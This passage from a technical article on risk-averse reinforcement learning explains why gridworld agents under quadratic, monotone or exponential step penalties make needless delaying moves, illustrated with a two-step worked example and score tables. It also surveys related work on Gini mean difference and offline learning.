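| Low | Shortest route | Shortest route |
| Intermediate | Through the gap, then two needless moves before the goal | The same at lower settings; at higher ones, a needless trip sideways and back |
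| High but not extreme | No safer route to the goal | At some settings, a longer and safer route to the goal |
| Extreme | Straight into a hazard | Straight into a hazard |

The monotone penalty added a sensible cautious route but did not remove the needless moves. An agent that makes two needless moves reaches the goal on the sixth move and collects a total of 30 instead of 32.

Cacciamani and colleagues defend the agent that heads straight for a hazard. They argue that an agent that avoided the hazards by wandering along the edges for all 35 steps would often lose 35 anyway, and sometimes more, so it may as well lose 35 at once. That reasoning suits an agent that cares almost only about the worst results, since heading straight for the hazard gives up a good chance of a total of 32.

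They also tried an exponential utility, which always increases with reward. The agent took a wider variety of routes and made no sideways trips, but at one setting it still made needless upward moves before entering the goal.

### Why the agent still waits

Under the quadratic penalty, the agent has two reasons to delay reaching the goal. Slips slow the agent in many episodes, so a high target for the fourth step would bring a large penalty whenever it had not received the goal reward by then. With a low target, the goal reward is a large deviation, so the agent avoids it until a later step, when the target can safely be high. The monotone penalty no longer punishes a reward for being far above its target. But Cacciamani and colleagues suggest that the agent may still prefer a late reward that counts in full to an early one that counts only in part.

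A two-step example shows that this reason is enough. Suppose an agent stands next to the goal. In half of all episodes, it slips on the first step and enters the goal on the second. In the other half, it can enter at once or wait, and waiting carries no risk. The reward is 35 for entering the goal and −1 for any other step, and θ is 0.1.

| | Enter at once if possible | Always wait |
|---|---|---|
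| Total reward without a slip | 35 | 34 |
| Total reward after a slip | 34 | 34 |
| Score with quadratic step penalties | 18.30 | 34.00 |
| Score with monotone step penalties | 21.50 | 34.00 |
| Score with exponential utility at each step | 23.16 | 34.00 |
| V_θ of the total reward | 34.49 | 34.00 |

Entering at once gives a total that is never lower and is higher half the time. All three step-by-step scores nevertheless favour waiting.

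If the agent always waits, the best targets are −1 for the first step and 35 for the second. With the first target, a reward of 35 on the first step counts as −29.8 under the quadratic penalty, which is worse than the −1 for waiting. Under the monotone penalty it counts as 4, so the correction ranks the larger reward higher on that step. But entering at once also ends the episode, and the agent loses the second-step reward of 35, which would have counted in full. Waiting therefore still scores higher, at −1 + 35 = 34 against 4. Respecting dominance within each step cannot rule out this preference for waiting, because entering early improves the first step's reward but worsens the second's.

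The random length of the episodes matters because the goal reward arrives at an uncertain time. Keeping every episode at two steps, with a reward of zero after the goal, would not help, because the second reward would then be either 0 or 35 and the monotone score for entering at once would fall to 9. This problem should not arise when the policy largely determines when rewards arrive, as in the sale of shares. Cacciamani and colleagues expect large rewards at unpredictable times to be uncommon in finance.

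Cacciamani and colleagues propose a further correction that would let the agent hold back part of a reward and count it at a later step. In the two-step example with a fixed length, an agent that enters at once could move 36 units from the first step to the second. Its counted rewards would then be −1 and 36, compared with −1 and 35 after a slip, and entering at once would score 34.49. They could not test the idea on the grid because the extra choice makes the exact inner search too slow. Their faster method, which uses neural networks, has difficulty finding the needless moves even when the agent cannot hold back rewards.

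### Monotone scores for the total reward

If only the total reward matters, and not how it is spread over time, a designer can avoid the needless delays by applying a monotone score to the total. Moldovan and Abbeel did this on the same grid, using policies that are optimal for an exponential utility of the total cost. As they made the agent more cautious, it chose longer and safer routes.

Researchers have also replaced the variance for reasons unrelated to dominance. In *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared nine penalties on the spread of the total reward. They found that the variance-based ones made learning unstable, while half of Gini's mean difference, a penalty that can respect dominance, was one of the two most consistent. The instability arises partly because the variance penalty requires estimates of squared totals, which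 are very sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

In *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, Kang and Kwon (2026) describe an agent that learns from recorded data. It scores each candidate action by a weighted average of the possible total rewards, with less weight on the higher ones, rather than by subtracting a penalty. In its exact form, the score equals the mean minus half of Gini's mean difference at one setting of its caution parameter. The weights are never negative, so improving a possible result cannot lower this exact score.
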